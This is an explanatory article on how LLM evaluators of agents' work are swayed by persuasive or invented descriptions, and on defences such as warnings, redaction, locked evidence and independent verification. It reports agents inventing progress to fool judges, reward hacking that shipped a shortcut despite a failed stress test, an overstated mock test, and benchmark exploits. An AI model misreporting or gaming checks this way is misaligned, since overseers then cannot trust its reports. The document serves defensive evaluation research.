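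Hwang and colleagues tested a similar warning, an instruction to ignore persuasion, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using the MATH benchmark. It partly reduced the effect of some sentences, such as those appealing to consistency or pity, but didn't work against those appealing to identity or reciprocity. These differences are hard to interpret because, even without a warning, the seven kinds of sentence had raised the scores the model gave by only 0.1% to 1.8%.

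Asking the same model to reason step by step tended to increase the effect. Hwang and colleagues found that the evaluator often included the persuasive language in its justification for the score.

More elaborate instructions can also cause errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin and Chen in which models often called correct code defective when comparing it with a written specification, and more elaborate prompts tended to make this mistake more common.

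### Telling the evaluator to ignore an earlier verdict

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both kinds of instruction to counter the influence of an earlier failing score. GPT-4.1 scored the same summary about relativity with and without metadata consisting of a revision label, an attempt number and the earlier score.

| Instructions | Average score without metadata | Average score with metadata | Change | Extra tokens used |
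|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | – |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 18% |
| Warning to ignore the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 6% |

The warning raised scores in both conditions but didn't reduce the drop. The average with metadata rose from 3.82 to 4.04, above the acceptance mark of 4. An operator who tried the warning only on resubmitted work would have seen this rise and might have concluded that the warning had worked.

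The warning stopped higher earlier scores from leading to higher new ones, which was one of its intended effects. However, GPT-4.1 still gave the summary a lower score when any earlier score was present.

The warning worked much better on the 441 items from the messaging-compliance system. In this test, every earlier label given to GPT-4.1 was wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and combine the items that the older model had misclassified with those it had classified correctly.

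| Instructions | Correct with the earlier label hidden | Correct with a wrong earlier label shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning to ignore the metadata | 229 | 213 | 16 |

The warning removed more than half of the loss, but hiding the label worked better under all three sets of instructions. The test favours hiding, because a correct label could have helped GPT-4.1 and the older model had been right about half the time. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows. They also advise operators to test any warning on their own model and task, since the same warning worked in one of these experiments and failed in the other.

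### Majority votes and longer reasoning

An operator can also use more computation for each verdict. *Gaming the Judge* took a majority vote over 4 to 32 separate judgments of the same run, and also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget. The table shows how much the rewritten notes raised the false positive rate at the smaller and larger budgets.

| Evaluator | Change in computation | Rise with a confident tone | Rise with invented progress |
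|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 to 32 votes | 23% to 15% | 93% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning | 23% to 12% | 36% to 22% |

The paper describes some of these changes in percentage points, but the figures match the relative increases it reports. For example, the 93% for GPT-4o matches the relative increase in its false positive rate from 29% to 56%. If the figures are relative, using 32 votes instead of 4 would lower that 56% only to about 53% and would take eight times as many calls. Claude's longer reasoning would lower its false positive rate from 22% to about 20%.

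Majority voting reduces random variation between judgments but doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Suppose a misleading description leads an evaluator to accept a failed run 40% of the time. If the judgments are independent, a majority vote of 5 judgments accepts the run 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 31 accepts it about 13% of the time. If the description raises the evaluator's acceptance rate to 60%, those figures become 68% and 87%. Adding votes therefore makes the result worse when the description persuades the evaluator more than half the time.

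Longer reasoning also had diminishing returns. Claude gained most of the benefit against a confident tone with a budget of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Claude's improvement seems to conflict with the results for step-by-step analysis, which made Qwen more susceptible to persuasion and increased GPT-4.1's drop on the relativity summary. But Claude was running in a mode built for extended reasoning, while the other two were instructed to write out their analysis. The tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

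### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tested two integrity checks on 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and 50 of their own fabricated papers. In Review-with-Detection, each reviewer wrote its usual review, labeled the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, and quoted passages as evidence. In Detection-Only, the reviewer gave only the label and the evidence.

In the table, the detection rate covers the fabricated papers and the false alarm rate the real ones.

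| Reviewer | Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini | With a review | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | With a review | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only o3 did clearly better, and only when it also wrote a review. In both set-ups, o4-mini flagged a larger share of the real papers than of the fabricated ones.

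o3's results differed greatly between the two checks, but its ability to tell fabricated papers from real ones may not have changed. The discrimination measure d′, used earlier for vulnerable code, is about 1.0 for both checks. Detection-Only seems mainly to have made o3 more likely to flag any paper, fabricated or real. The estimate is rough because o3 missed only one fabricated paper under Detection-Only, and a second miss would have lowered d′ to about 0.8.

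Even o3's better result would be hard to use where fabrication is rare. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 10 are fabricated. With the first check, o3 would flag about 8 of the fabricated papers and 445 of the real ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

Adding the check to the review also raised acceptance, from 28% to 44% of papers at the higher pass mark and from 37% to 58% at the lower one. The share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern rose as well, from 57% to 86%.

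These figures appear to cover all 100 papers, half of them real, so some or all of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. The published totals don't show how many of the extra acceptances were for fabricated papers. More expressions of concern didn't lead to lower ratings overall. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 labelled nearly every paper as supported and may have rated them to match, which could explain this.

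Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would ensure that a reviewer model's concerns affect the decision. But with o3's labels, the rule would send 45% of real papers and 82% of fabricated ones to a person.

### Recording evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues designed a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference for comparing two summaries. It is meant to stop an evaluator from choosing the summary with the better label and then justifying the choice.

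1. For each summary, the evaluator writes a short note on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages from the source document. The notes are then locked, so it can't edit them.
2. The evaluator scores each summary on the four criteria, using only the locked notes.
3. The scores for each summary are combined into a weighted total, and the higher total wins.

With equal weights, a summary scoring 4, 3, 5 and 4 would average 4.0 and beat one scoring 3, 4, 4 and 4, which would average 3.75. A more impressive label on the lower-scoring summary can't lead the evaluator to reverse that ranking at the end.

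Tapwal and colleagues report that verdicts and explanations depended much less on labels under this protocol than under the baselines. They also tested scoring by the same four criteria without locked notes, which they argue leaves an evaluator more room to rationalise a choice it has already made.

Locked notes can still be unfair. If the evaluator can see the labels in the first step, it may look harder for faults in one summary than in the other, and the later steps will carry that bias into the ranking.

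*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) found that a similar procedure can make verdicts worse. Two proprietary evaluators each judged 500 comparisons from each of three datasets. When they had to base their verdicts only on a saved record of evidence, the verdicts agreed less often with human preferences and depended more on the order of the answers. The procedure also used more computation. Asking for structured evidence and a verdict in a single call didn't cause the same deterioration.

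A likely reason is that the evaluator couldn't return to the original answers when it gave its verdict. If its notes left out an error, it couldn't recover that error later. The experiment can't confirm this, because the procedure also added a call, froze the record and separated collecting evidence from making the decision.

Tapwal and colleagues' main experiments couldn't have revealed such a loss of accuracy, because nearly all the pairs were effectively ties and there was usually no better summary to choose. Their results show that the protocol reduces the influence of labels, but not that it leads to better choices.

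### Hiding the description from code reviewers

Redaction goes further than a warning, since an evaluator can't be swayed by text it never sees. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction on the harmful code changes that Claude Code and CodeRabbit had accepted because of tailored descriptions. They first removed the pull request's description, then also removed the commit message (the author's note on a saved change) and the code comments.

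| Text hidden from the tool | Claude Code accepted (of 17) | CodeRabbit accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

These counts include unclear verdicts as acceptances. If only clear approvals count, Claude Code still accepted 4 of 17 changes when the description was hidden, and CodeRabbit still accepted 9 of the 15 it was tested on. When all three kinds of text were hidden, the tools accepted only changes that they had also accepted with a plain description.

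Some of these changes would have failed a second review anyway. When the researchers resubmitted the accepted versions without hiding anything, Claude Code accepted them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66% of the time. At those rates, one further review would reject about 4 of Claude Code's 17 accepted changes and 5 of CodeRabbit's 15 by chance alone. Hiding the description removed 12 of Claude Code's acceptances, far more than chance would explain. It removed only 4 of CodeRabbit's (or 6, counting unclear verdicts as removed), so it may have had no effect of its own on CodeRabbit.

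Comments and commit messages could still influence CodeRabbit. It let one harmful change through when only the comments remained, and a different one when only the commit message remained. An operator who hides the description field may therefore gain little if the same claims appear elsewhere in the submission.

Full redaction worked well in this test, but every change was harmful, so rejecting everything would have given a perfect result. Without harmless changes, the test couldn't measure how many good changes a tool would reject because it couldn't read their purpose. One example is a change that deliberately removes a limit on file size. The submitters had also written their text for a tool that could read it, and had no chance to adapt to redaction.

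### Hiding an agent's reasoning

The 800 runs in *Gaming the Judge* included both successes and failures, so the researchers could measure how much withholding the agents' reasoning worsened evaluators' judgments. When they removed the original reasoning, recall fell for many evaluators, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini.

The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, also fell for many of them, though they didn't necessarily become worse at telling success from failure. With the reasoning, o4-mini had 80% recall and a 6% false positive rate, which gives an F1 of about 0.87 on these runs. At 67% recall, its F1 could be no higher than 0.80, even if it accepted no failed runs.

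Hiding the description probably impairs the evaluation of web agents more than code review, because the rest of a web agent's record is harder to understand. A code change shows every line the author added or removed, and a review tool can search the rest of the project. A web agent's log may show only that the agent typed some words into element 1604. Without the agent's reasoning, which explains that this element is the site's search box, the evaluator may fail to recognise a successful run.

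The questions also differ in difficulty. An evaluator may be able to tell from the code alone whether a change is dangerous, but it is often harder to tell whether a series of clicks completed a traveller's request, especially if no screenshot shows the final result.

But the contrast between the two studies also comes from their designs, since only one could measure lost recall. A test on legitimate changes might show that redaction hurts code review too.

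### Whether the defences only make evaluators stricter

*Gaming the Judge* suggests that the defences mostly make evaluators stricter rather than better at telling real progress from false claims. Across the evaluators tested, removing the reasoning or adding a strong warning reduced the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% of its original value, but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The evaluators with the lowest false positive rates on rewritten runs also had the lowest recall.

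The smaller rise in false positives doesn't settle whether the warning made descriptions less influential, since a stricter evaluator will usually show a smaller rise even if descriptions influence it as much as before. Suppose, for example, that GPT-4o accepts a run when its overall impression exceeds a threshold, that its impressions of good and bad runs follow normal curves of equal width, and that invented progress improves its impression of every failed run by the same amount. The warning could then have reduced the rise from 27 points to 18 in two ways.

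| | Recall | False positive rate, original reasoning | False positive rate, invented progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (published figures) | 92% | 29% | 56% |
| Warning only makes it stricter (calculated) | 75% | 10% | 28% |
| Warning only makes it harder to sway (calculated) | 92% | 29% | 47% |

The last two rows have the same 18-point rise but different recall. In the same calculation, reducing GPT-4o's flip rate by 30% to 40% through strictness alone would lower recall by about 9 to 13 points. The reported losses of 10 to 20 points are at least that large, which supports the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it, because those losses cover several evaluators and defences, while the calculation uses only GPT-4o's error rates.

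A stricter evaluator can still be worth having. Suppose it reviews 1,000 deliverables, of which 600 are good, and every failed one comes with invented progress. Going from the first row of the table to the second would prevent 112 wrong acceptances and cause 102 wrong rejections. This is worthwhile if accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, as it probably does for a change that could open a security hole. If no progress were invented, the same strictness would prevent only 76 wrong acceptances and still cause 102 wrong rejections.

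Not every result fits this explanation. With the warning on the compliance items, GPT-4.1 corrected 23% of the older model's mistakes while seeing the wrong label, up from 11% without it. Its accuracy on the items that the older model had classified correctly also rose, from 68% to 74%. Greater strictness would not easily produce both gains, because there were three possible classes and the false labels erred in different directions. The warning seems to have made GPT-4.1 rely less on the label.

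The compliance task may have been easier to protect because the misleading information was a single label, and GPT-4.1 could judge the message without it. An agent's notes mix false claims with explanations that the evaluator needs in order to follow the run, so an evaluator that discounts all the notes also loses useful information.

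## Checking the work against evidence

Unlike a warning or a majority vote, evidence-based checking gives an evaluator new material, because someone opens the file, runs the program or looks up the reservation. The verdict then depends on the results, and the submitter's description is mainly a guide to where to look.

### From a request to a verdict

Checking systems differ in their details, but a full procedure has six steps:

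1. Turn the task into separate conditions that good work must meet, without consulting the submitter's account.
2. Treat each claim in the description as a question.
3. Choose a check for each condition or question, and decide what kind of evidence could settle it.
4. Run the check and save its output.
5. Mark anything that no available check can settle.
6. Compute the verdict from the saved results by a fixed rule.

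Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet room at a particular hotel from 30 March for under $200. In its closing message, the agent says it booked one from that date for $180.

| Condition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reservation exists at the right hotel | Look it up in the hotel's system | Holds |
| It starts on 30 March | Read the date in the reservation | Refuted: it starts on 31 March |
| It costs less than $200 | Read the price in the reservation | Holds |
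| The room is quiet | None available | Not checked |

The evaluator rejects the booking because the rule here requires rejection if even one condition is refuted. The agent's claim about 30 March gave the evaluator something to check, but it wasn't evidence that the date was right. If the date had been right, the accurate verdict would have been that the booking met every condition anyone could check, but that the quietness of the room was still unknown.

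The evaluator should write down the conditions before it reads the agent's notes. In the search for Suez cruises, Gemini read the notes and decided that finding no cruises was a valid outcome. Changing the task like this would have been harder if Gemini had already written down "list the durations of the cruises".

### Six roles and a fixed program

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that Sun and colleagues built to check agents' runs, divides the procedure among six LLM roles.

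| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Breaks the agent's record and final answer into separate claims, before any check has run |
| Compiler | Turns the task and the claims into conditions to check |
| Critic | Looks for conditions that would let bad work pass or reject good work |
| Oracle | Proposes ways to check each condition |
| Executor | Runs the chosen check and saves the evidence |
| Judger | Reviews whether the check was suitable and ran properly |

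An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between the roles and computes every verdict, so none of the roles can award a pass. When the compiler writes the conditions for the final outcome, it receives only the task and information from before the run, so an agent can't narrow its own goal by reporting, for example, that the provided tests pass.

The orchestrator gives one of five verdicts:

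| Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required condition held, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every required condition held, but some of the evidence was limited |
| Partial | Every check that ran held, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check failed to complete, or all the evidence came from the agent's record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that a required condition did not hold |

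The system saves the claims, checks, evidence and verdict as a certificate, so that another person can examine or rerun them.

In one run, an agent had to write a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v that A only scales, so Av = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The program's answers had to satisfy this equation within a small tolerance.

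The agent used a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. If the top row is (a, b), the program returns (b, λ − a), scaled to length 1, as the eigenvector. This is normally correct in exact arithmetic, but the executor tested 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed. In that matrix, a was about −5.4 × 10²³, and λ was so close to it that the computer stored the same number for both. The program therefore calculated λ − a as zero and returned (−1, 0). The second components of Av and λv, which should be equal, were 0.53 and 0.

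The verifier also confirmed that a different formula works on this matrix, so the requirement could be met. The verifier saved the matrix and both sides of the equation, and the orchestrator marked the run as refuted. The benchmark had given the run full marks because its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task. That label is debatable because the failure involves a matrix whose entries differ by a factor of about 10²⁴, which few users would supply. However, the agent delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix.

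### Accuracy on 445 runs

To measure accuracy, Sun and colleagues used 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each of the 89 tasks had five runs, and the verifier had to pick the best of the five. The researchers replayed each run's commands to recreate the files it had left behind.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the baseline method, which compares runs by reading their trajectories. An ordinary LLM judge reports only its most likely score, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. LLM-as-a-Verifier instead averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model puts 60% on a score of 12 and 40% on 13, the result is 12.4.

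| Method | Model | Tasks credited (of 89) | Tasks credited where some runs passed and others failed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, score probabilities | DeepSeek V4 Flash | About 78 | About 28 |
| Perfect choice | – | 86 | 36 |

The 80 out of 89 is not the share of runs that Agent-as-a-Verifier judged correctly. In 53 of the tasks, all five runs passed or all five failed, so the choice of run made no difference.

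The comparison on the other 36 tasks also favours Agent-as-a-Verifier in two ways. First, it gets full credit when a passing run ties with a failing one for the top rank, and its coarse verdicts make ties more likely than finely graded scores do. Second, GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide the probabilities of its scores, so the baseline with the same model ran without its main feature. The baseline that did have the probabilities came within about two tasks of Agent-as-a-Verifier, though it used a different model.

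The six-task lead over the same-model baseline is also small. If the two methods disagreed on only those six tasks, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker if each method also succeeded on some tasks where the other failed.

Sun and colleagues then let an agent consult the verifier while it worked. The agent received failed checks and counterexamples before it finished.

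| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too small a difference for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by mathematical analysis, and the agent corrected it.

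The gains are consistent across the three benchmarks, but some may come from extra computation. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if the agent tried to stop without a certificate. The researchers did not give the unassisted agent the same amount of computation. They also ran each task only once per condition.

Checking a Terminal-Bench run took tens of minutes, while producing it took about 3 minutes and cost $0.02. The baseline needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds. When the agent consulted the verifier during its work, the total time rose about tenfold.

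### When the evidence comes from the agent

Agent-as-a-Verifier chose wrongly on six of the 36 tasks. In two of them, it verified a failing run because its checks relied on material the agent had produced. In one, the agent had to recover a database, and the verifier compared the result with the agent's own repaired copy, so the same error was in both the work and the standard for judging it.

In another task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth, but it ranked them wrongly. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the delivered document against the ranking in the agent's log, found that it matched, and verified the run. When the researchers replaced Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role, the verdict changed to partial. Terra confirmed what the log and the file contained but did not accept that the ranking was right.

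This is a more serious problem than a confident closing message because the log was genuine. The agent had run the ranking program, and it had printed that order. To get independent evidence, an evaluator has to repeat the ranking itself or compare it with a trusted answer.

Using a stronger model, Terra, didn't fix every error. It made the same mistake as Luna on the repaired database. Both models also judged a correct run to be wrong because its program used Python's standard `sys` module, while the task mentioned only three other libraries. Over-literal readings like this caused two of the six wrong choices. In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run, in one case because the test environment couldn't run a required image-segmentation model.

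### Inspecting files and live programs

Sun and colleagues could recreate each run's files because the tasks ran in containers, which are self-contained copies of a computer environment. An evaluator can't always recreate a browser session or an open desktop application from a log. NorthCUA, a system for training agents that operate computers, instead keeps the original environment running until its evaluator finishes.

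The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator that can search the recorded run and inspect the live environment. It can take new screenshots, run read-only commands, open files and use the agent's browser session with its tabs still open. The system derives criteria from the user's request before the evaluator scores the run.

Suppose a user wants a PDF of an invoice workbook with the overdue invoices highlighted. The log may show that the agent ran the export command, but the export could have failed. Even if the PDF exists, it may be blank or out of date. The evaluator has to open it and compare it with the workbook to check that the right invoices are highlighted.

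An evaluator that can click and type can also change what it is inspecting. NorthCUA therefore saves evidence from the end of the run before the inspection begins, and it logs the evaluator's actions separately from the agent's. If the evaluator accidentally changes a setting, the separate log makes it possible to trace the change to the evaluator rather than the agent.

NorthCUA's headline results measure the trained agents, not how much live inspection improves verdicts. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 judged runs more accurately with tools than without, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of live inspection either.

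An evaluator that has both a log and the live state needs a rule for cases where they disagree. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a checking program for each task before anyone attempts it. If comparing the environment before and after the run can settle whether a requirement was met, the program uses that result, and messages from the agent being evaluated can't override it. The program uses the messages only for what the state can't show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before making a refund.

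In one customer-service task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. A checking program written by an ordinary coding agent accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The program from Veritas rejected the same run because the database contained no record of an identity check.

### Why findings and grades should be separate

A check can uncover a serious fault without changing the grade. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they tested an AI auditor of research for *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They propose replacing the traditional paper with a structured package of claims, code, raw results and a record of failed attempts. Their auditor reads the package, lists its faults and rates it from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

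The researchers planted faults in 23 packages, including a claim in favour of an approach that the package's own research record marked as a dead end. The auditor noticed this contradiction in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. It still gave those 22 a 3 or 4 for the relevant quality, although its instructions prescribed a 1 when the record contradicts the claims.

Similarly, o3 recommended about a third of the papers it had flagged for integrity concerns. In both cases the model wrote down the problem and then rated the work separately. Liu and colleagues recommend calculating the scores from the list of findings. If a critical finding limited the score to 2, for example, none of the 22 packages could have received a 3 or 4.

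Separating the two steps also limits how much a persuasive description can affect the grade. When the evaluator assigns the final grade, it can't excuse a wrong date just because the rest of the account sounds competent. A description could still persuade it to leave the fault off the list or call it minor, so each finding needs evidence and the severity levels need clear definitions.

Severity is hard to define. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) had two Claude models grade findings from audits of software libraries. The models agreed on 47 of 50 randomly chosen findings. In a separate group of 17 findings about contracts, one model dismissed 14 as trivial, while the other rated 14 as real problems. A rule that rejects software for any real problem would have given very different results depending on which model did the grading.

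A strict rule also turns every unimportant finding into a rejection. In a trial in *CrossAudit* (2026), auditors examined 30 synthetic pieces of research, ten of which had no planted defects. One configuration blocked all ten of these, though many of its objections were technically correct. Agent-as-a-Verifier guards against this by separating required conditions from advisory ones and letting only a failed required condition refute the work.

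### Reports that carry their evidence

Checking is easier when the submitter has to attach evidence to each claim. In Liu and colleagues' packages, every claim must include a statement, its current status, a description of what would disprove it and a link to the experiments that support it. The raw results are in a separate folder.

The same format would have helped with the OpenCode plugin that hung at start-up. The agent based its report on a 19-millisecond test with a mock client. If it had been required to state what would disprove its claim, the natural answer would have been that OpenCode still hangs when a user starts it. An evaluator could then have seen from the attached log that the agent hadn't tested for this.

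Liu and colleagues check the packages at three levels. A simple script spends seconds looking for missing fields and broken links. The AI auditor then takes minutes to assess whether the evidence supports the claims. Finally, a coding agent spends hours or days rerunning small versions of the main experiments. It receives the code but not the reported numbers, so it can't copy them. If testing a claim would exceed the computing budget, the claim stays marked as unverified.

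The test with planted faults concerned the second level. The last column of the table is worked out from the script's published rules.

| Planted fault | Found by the auditor (of 23) | Would the simple script find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 | Yes |
| A claim without a description of what would disprove it | 21 | Yes |
| An experiment linked to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 | Yes |
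| A claim much broader than its evidence | 23 | No |
| A claim for an approach that the record marks as a dead end | 23 | No |

The auditor was weakest at noticing experiments that no claim mentioned, because it worked through the claims one by one. A script can find these omissions every time, so operators should use ordinary code for mechanical checks and save the language model for faults that require reading.

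Liu and colleagues report high detection rates, but they counted only whether the auditor found the planted faults, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The invented claims also cited experiments that weren't in the package, whereas a dishonest author could invent the experiment's record too. Only the rerun at the third level would then have a good chance of exposing the claim.

Many correct reports will not meet this standard. In the Rust audits, 17 of 50 randomly chosen findings included only a code fragment or an argument, not a program that anyone could run. Neither grader judged any of the 50 to be false. An evaluator should label claims without runnable evidence as unverified rather than reject them, because rejecting them all would discard useful findings.

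When a report doesn't include evidence, an evaluator can still split it into claims and compare each one with the log. This is harder than it sounds, as GPT-6 Astra's many misses in Yang and colleagues' study showed.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) measured both kinds of error on about 225 records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. An LLM judge flagged 92.2% of the records in which a human reviewer had found a hallucination, but about one in five of its flags was wrong by the reviewer's standard. The judge and the reviewer agreed only slightly on which records contained errors of logic or reference. A person took 8 to 12 minutes to read a record, so even a judge that raised many false alarms could save time if people reviewed only the flagged records.

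### Contracts that a proof can settle

Some tasks can be checked with a mathematical proof. The client writes the requirement in a formal language, the provider submits the work with a proof that it meets the requirement, and a small program checks every step. *ERC-8183*, the draft escrow standard, allows the evaluator to be a contract that verifies a proof. Such a contract doesn't read the provider's description, so the description's wording can't affect the result.

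A proof shows only that the work meets the formal requirement. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its author can prove it. To rule this out, the client also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A language model that translates the client's request into the formal requirement can make this kind of mistake. Sun and colleagues allow proofs as one type of check but stress that Agent-as-a-Verifier as a whole isn't a proof system, since models still interpret the task and review the evidence. Proofs also help little with a hotel booking, because a theorem can't establish what is in the hotel's database.

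### Incomplete and overly strict checks

Even carefully reviewed tests can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues recount the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI then selected a cleaner set of 500 from the tasks that passed. A year later, 26 of these still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

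Submitters can also exploit weak tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit in which an exploit scored 100% on that cleaner set, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. A test result is independent evidence only if the submitter can't alter the test or the environment it runs in.

Automatically written checks tend to err in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of Veritas's checking programs with official verdicts that they had screened for errors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

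kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on the cleaner SWE-bench set, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, with missing verdicts counted as errors. If both sets of verdicts pass 60% of the work, chance agreement is 52%. A kappa of 0.79 then means about 90% of the verdicts match, and 0.47 means about 75% do.

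On Terminal-Bench, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are known to be correct. Veritas gives its coding agent rules for writing checks, such as making each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Without these rules, the agent wrote more checks for the customer-service tasks and rejected more correct work, and kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25. Adding checks therefore doesn't always make a verdict more reliable.

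Some conditions are missing from the task description. One checking program rejected a correct flight booking with a free bag because it didn't account for the customer's membership, which affected the baggage allowance. Veritas gives its coding agent a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, and the agent looks up those that apply. When the researchers gave the library and the other additions to the agent that had written the faulty program, its new program accepted the booking.

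Auditors can also stop too early. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted two defects in records of agents' work but told the auditors in the prompt that there was only one. Depending on the model and task, the auditors reported exactly one defect in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most a third. The false hint may have caused some of this, but the second defect may also have been hard to find. Checking every condition separately keeps the audit going after the first fault is found.

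Other qualities can't be checked by running a test. Of the ten defect types in *CrossAudit*, four suit mechanical checks and six require someone to read the work. Liu and colleagues leave a paper's significance, novelty and taste to human reviewers. A description could influence these judgments even if the evaluator has verified every factual claim in it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth paying for if accepting the bad work it catches would cost more than the check plus the good work it wrongly rejects. In the earlier example with invented progress, the evaluator accepted 764 deliverables, of which 224 were bad. Suppose each wrong acceptance or rejection costs the client $10, and a follow-up check catches 90% of the bad deliverables.

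| Good work wrongly rejected | Saved per deliverable on bad work | Lost per deliverable on good work | Net gain before paying for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.64 | $0.35 | $2.29 |
| 55% | $2.64 | $3.89 | −$1.25 |

The first check benefits the client as long as it costs less than $2.29. The second check does more harm than good even if it is free. Its 55% figure is the share of Terminal-Bench reference solutions that Veritas's programs failed to accept, but a real market would have a different mix of work.

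Doing the quick checks first also saves time. If a script finds in seconds that a promised file is missing, the operator doesn't need to spend tens of minutes on the rest. They can keep the slow checks for work that passes the quick ones and could do serious damage if it were wrong.

### Tests with misleading descriptions

Sun and colleagues cite *Gaming the Judge* as a reason to inspect the delivered work, but they did not rewrite any agent's account of its work to test whether Agent-as-a-Verifier would change its verdict. Their results show that it can choose between runs, but not whether it can resist false claims about a run.

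Its design should help, because the compiler sets the conditions for the final outcome without seeing the agent's account, and the agent's record alone isn't enough for a pass. But the roles that choose and run the checks can read files the agent wrote, including any comments in them. Luna's mistake with the ranked documents also shows that a verifier may treat the agent's output as the right answer. A misleading account could make that mistake more likely by presenting the output as already validated.

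Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test. For the customer-service tasks, they removed the last database change from agents' runs. If the messages stayed the same, some of these runs would have included unsupported claims of success. The main results combine these runs with others, so they don't show how often such claims misled the checking programs.

Liu and colleagues planted false claims, and their auditor found every invented or exaggerated one. However, the auditor read the packages without rerunning any experiments. The researchers also didn't compare plain and persuasive versions of the same false claim.

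A direct test could reuse the 445 Terminal-Bench runs. Researchers would keep the commands and files, replace each agent's reasoning and closing message with invented claims of progress, and count how many verdicts changed. They would also need to run the verifier several times on the unaltered versions to account for random variation in its verdicts.
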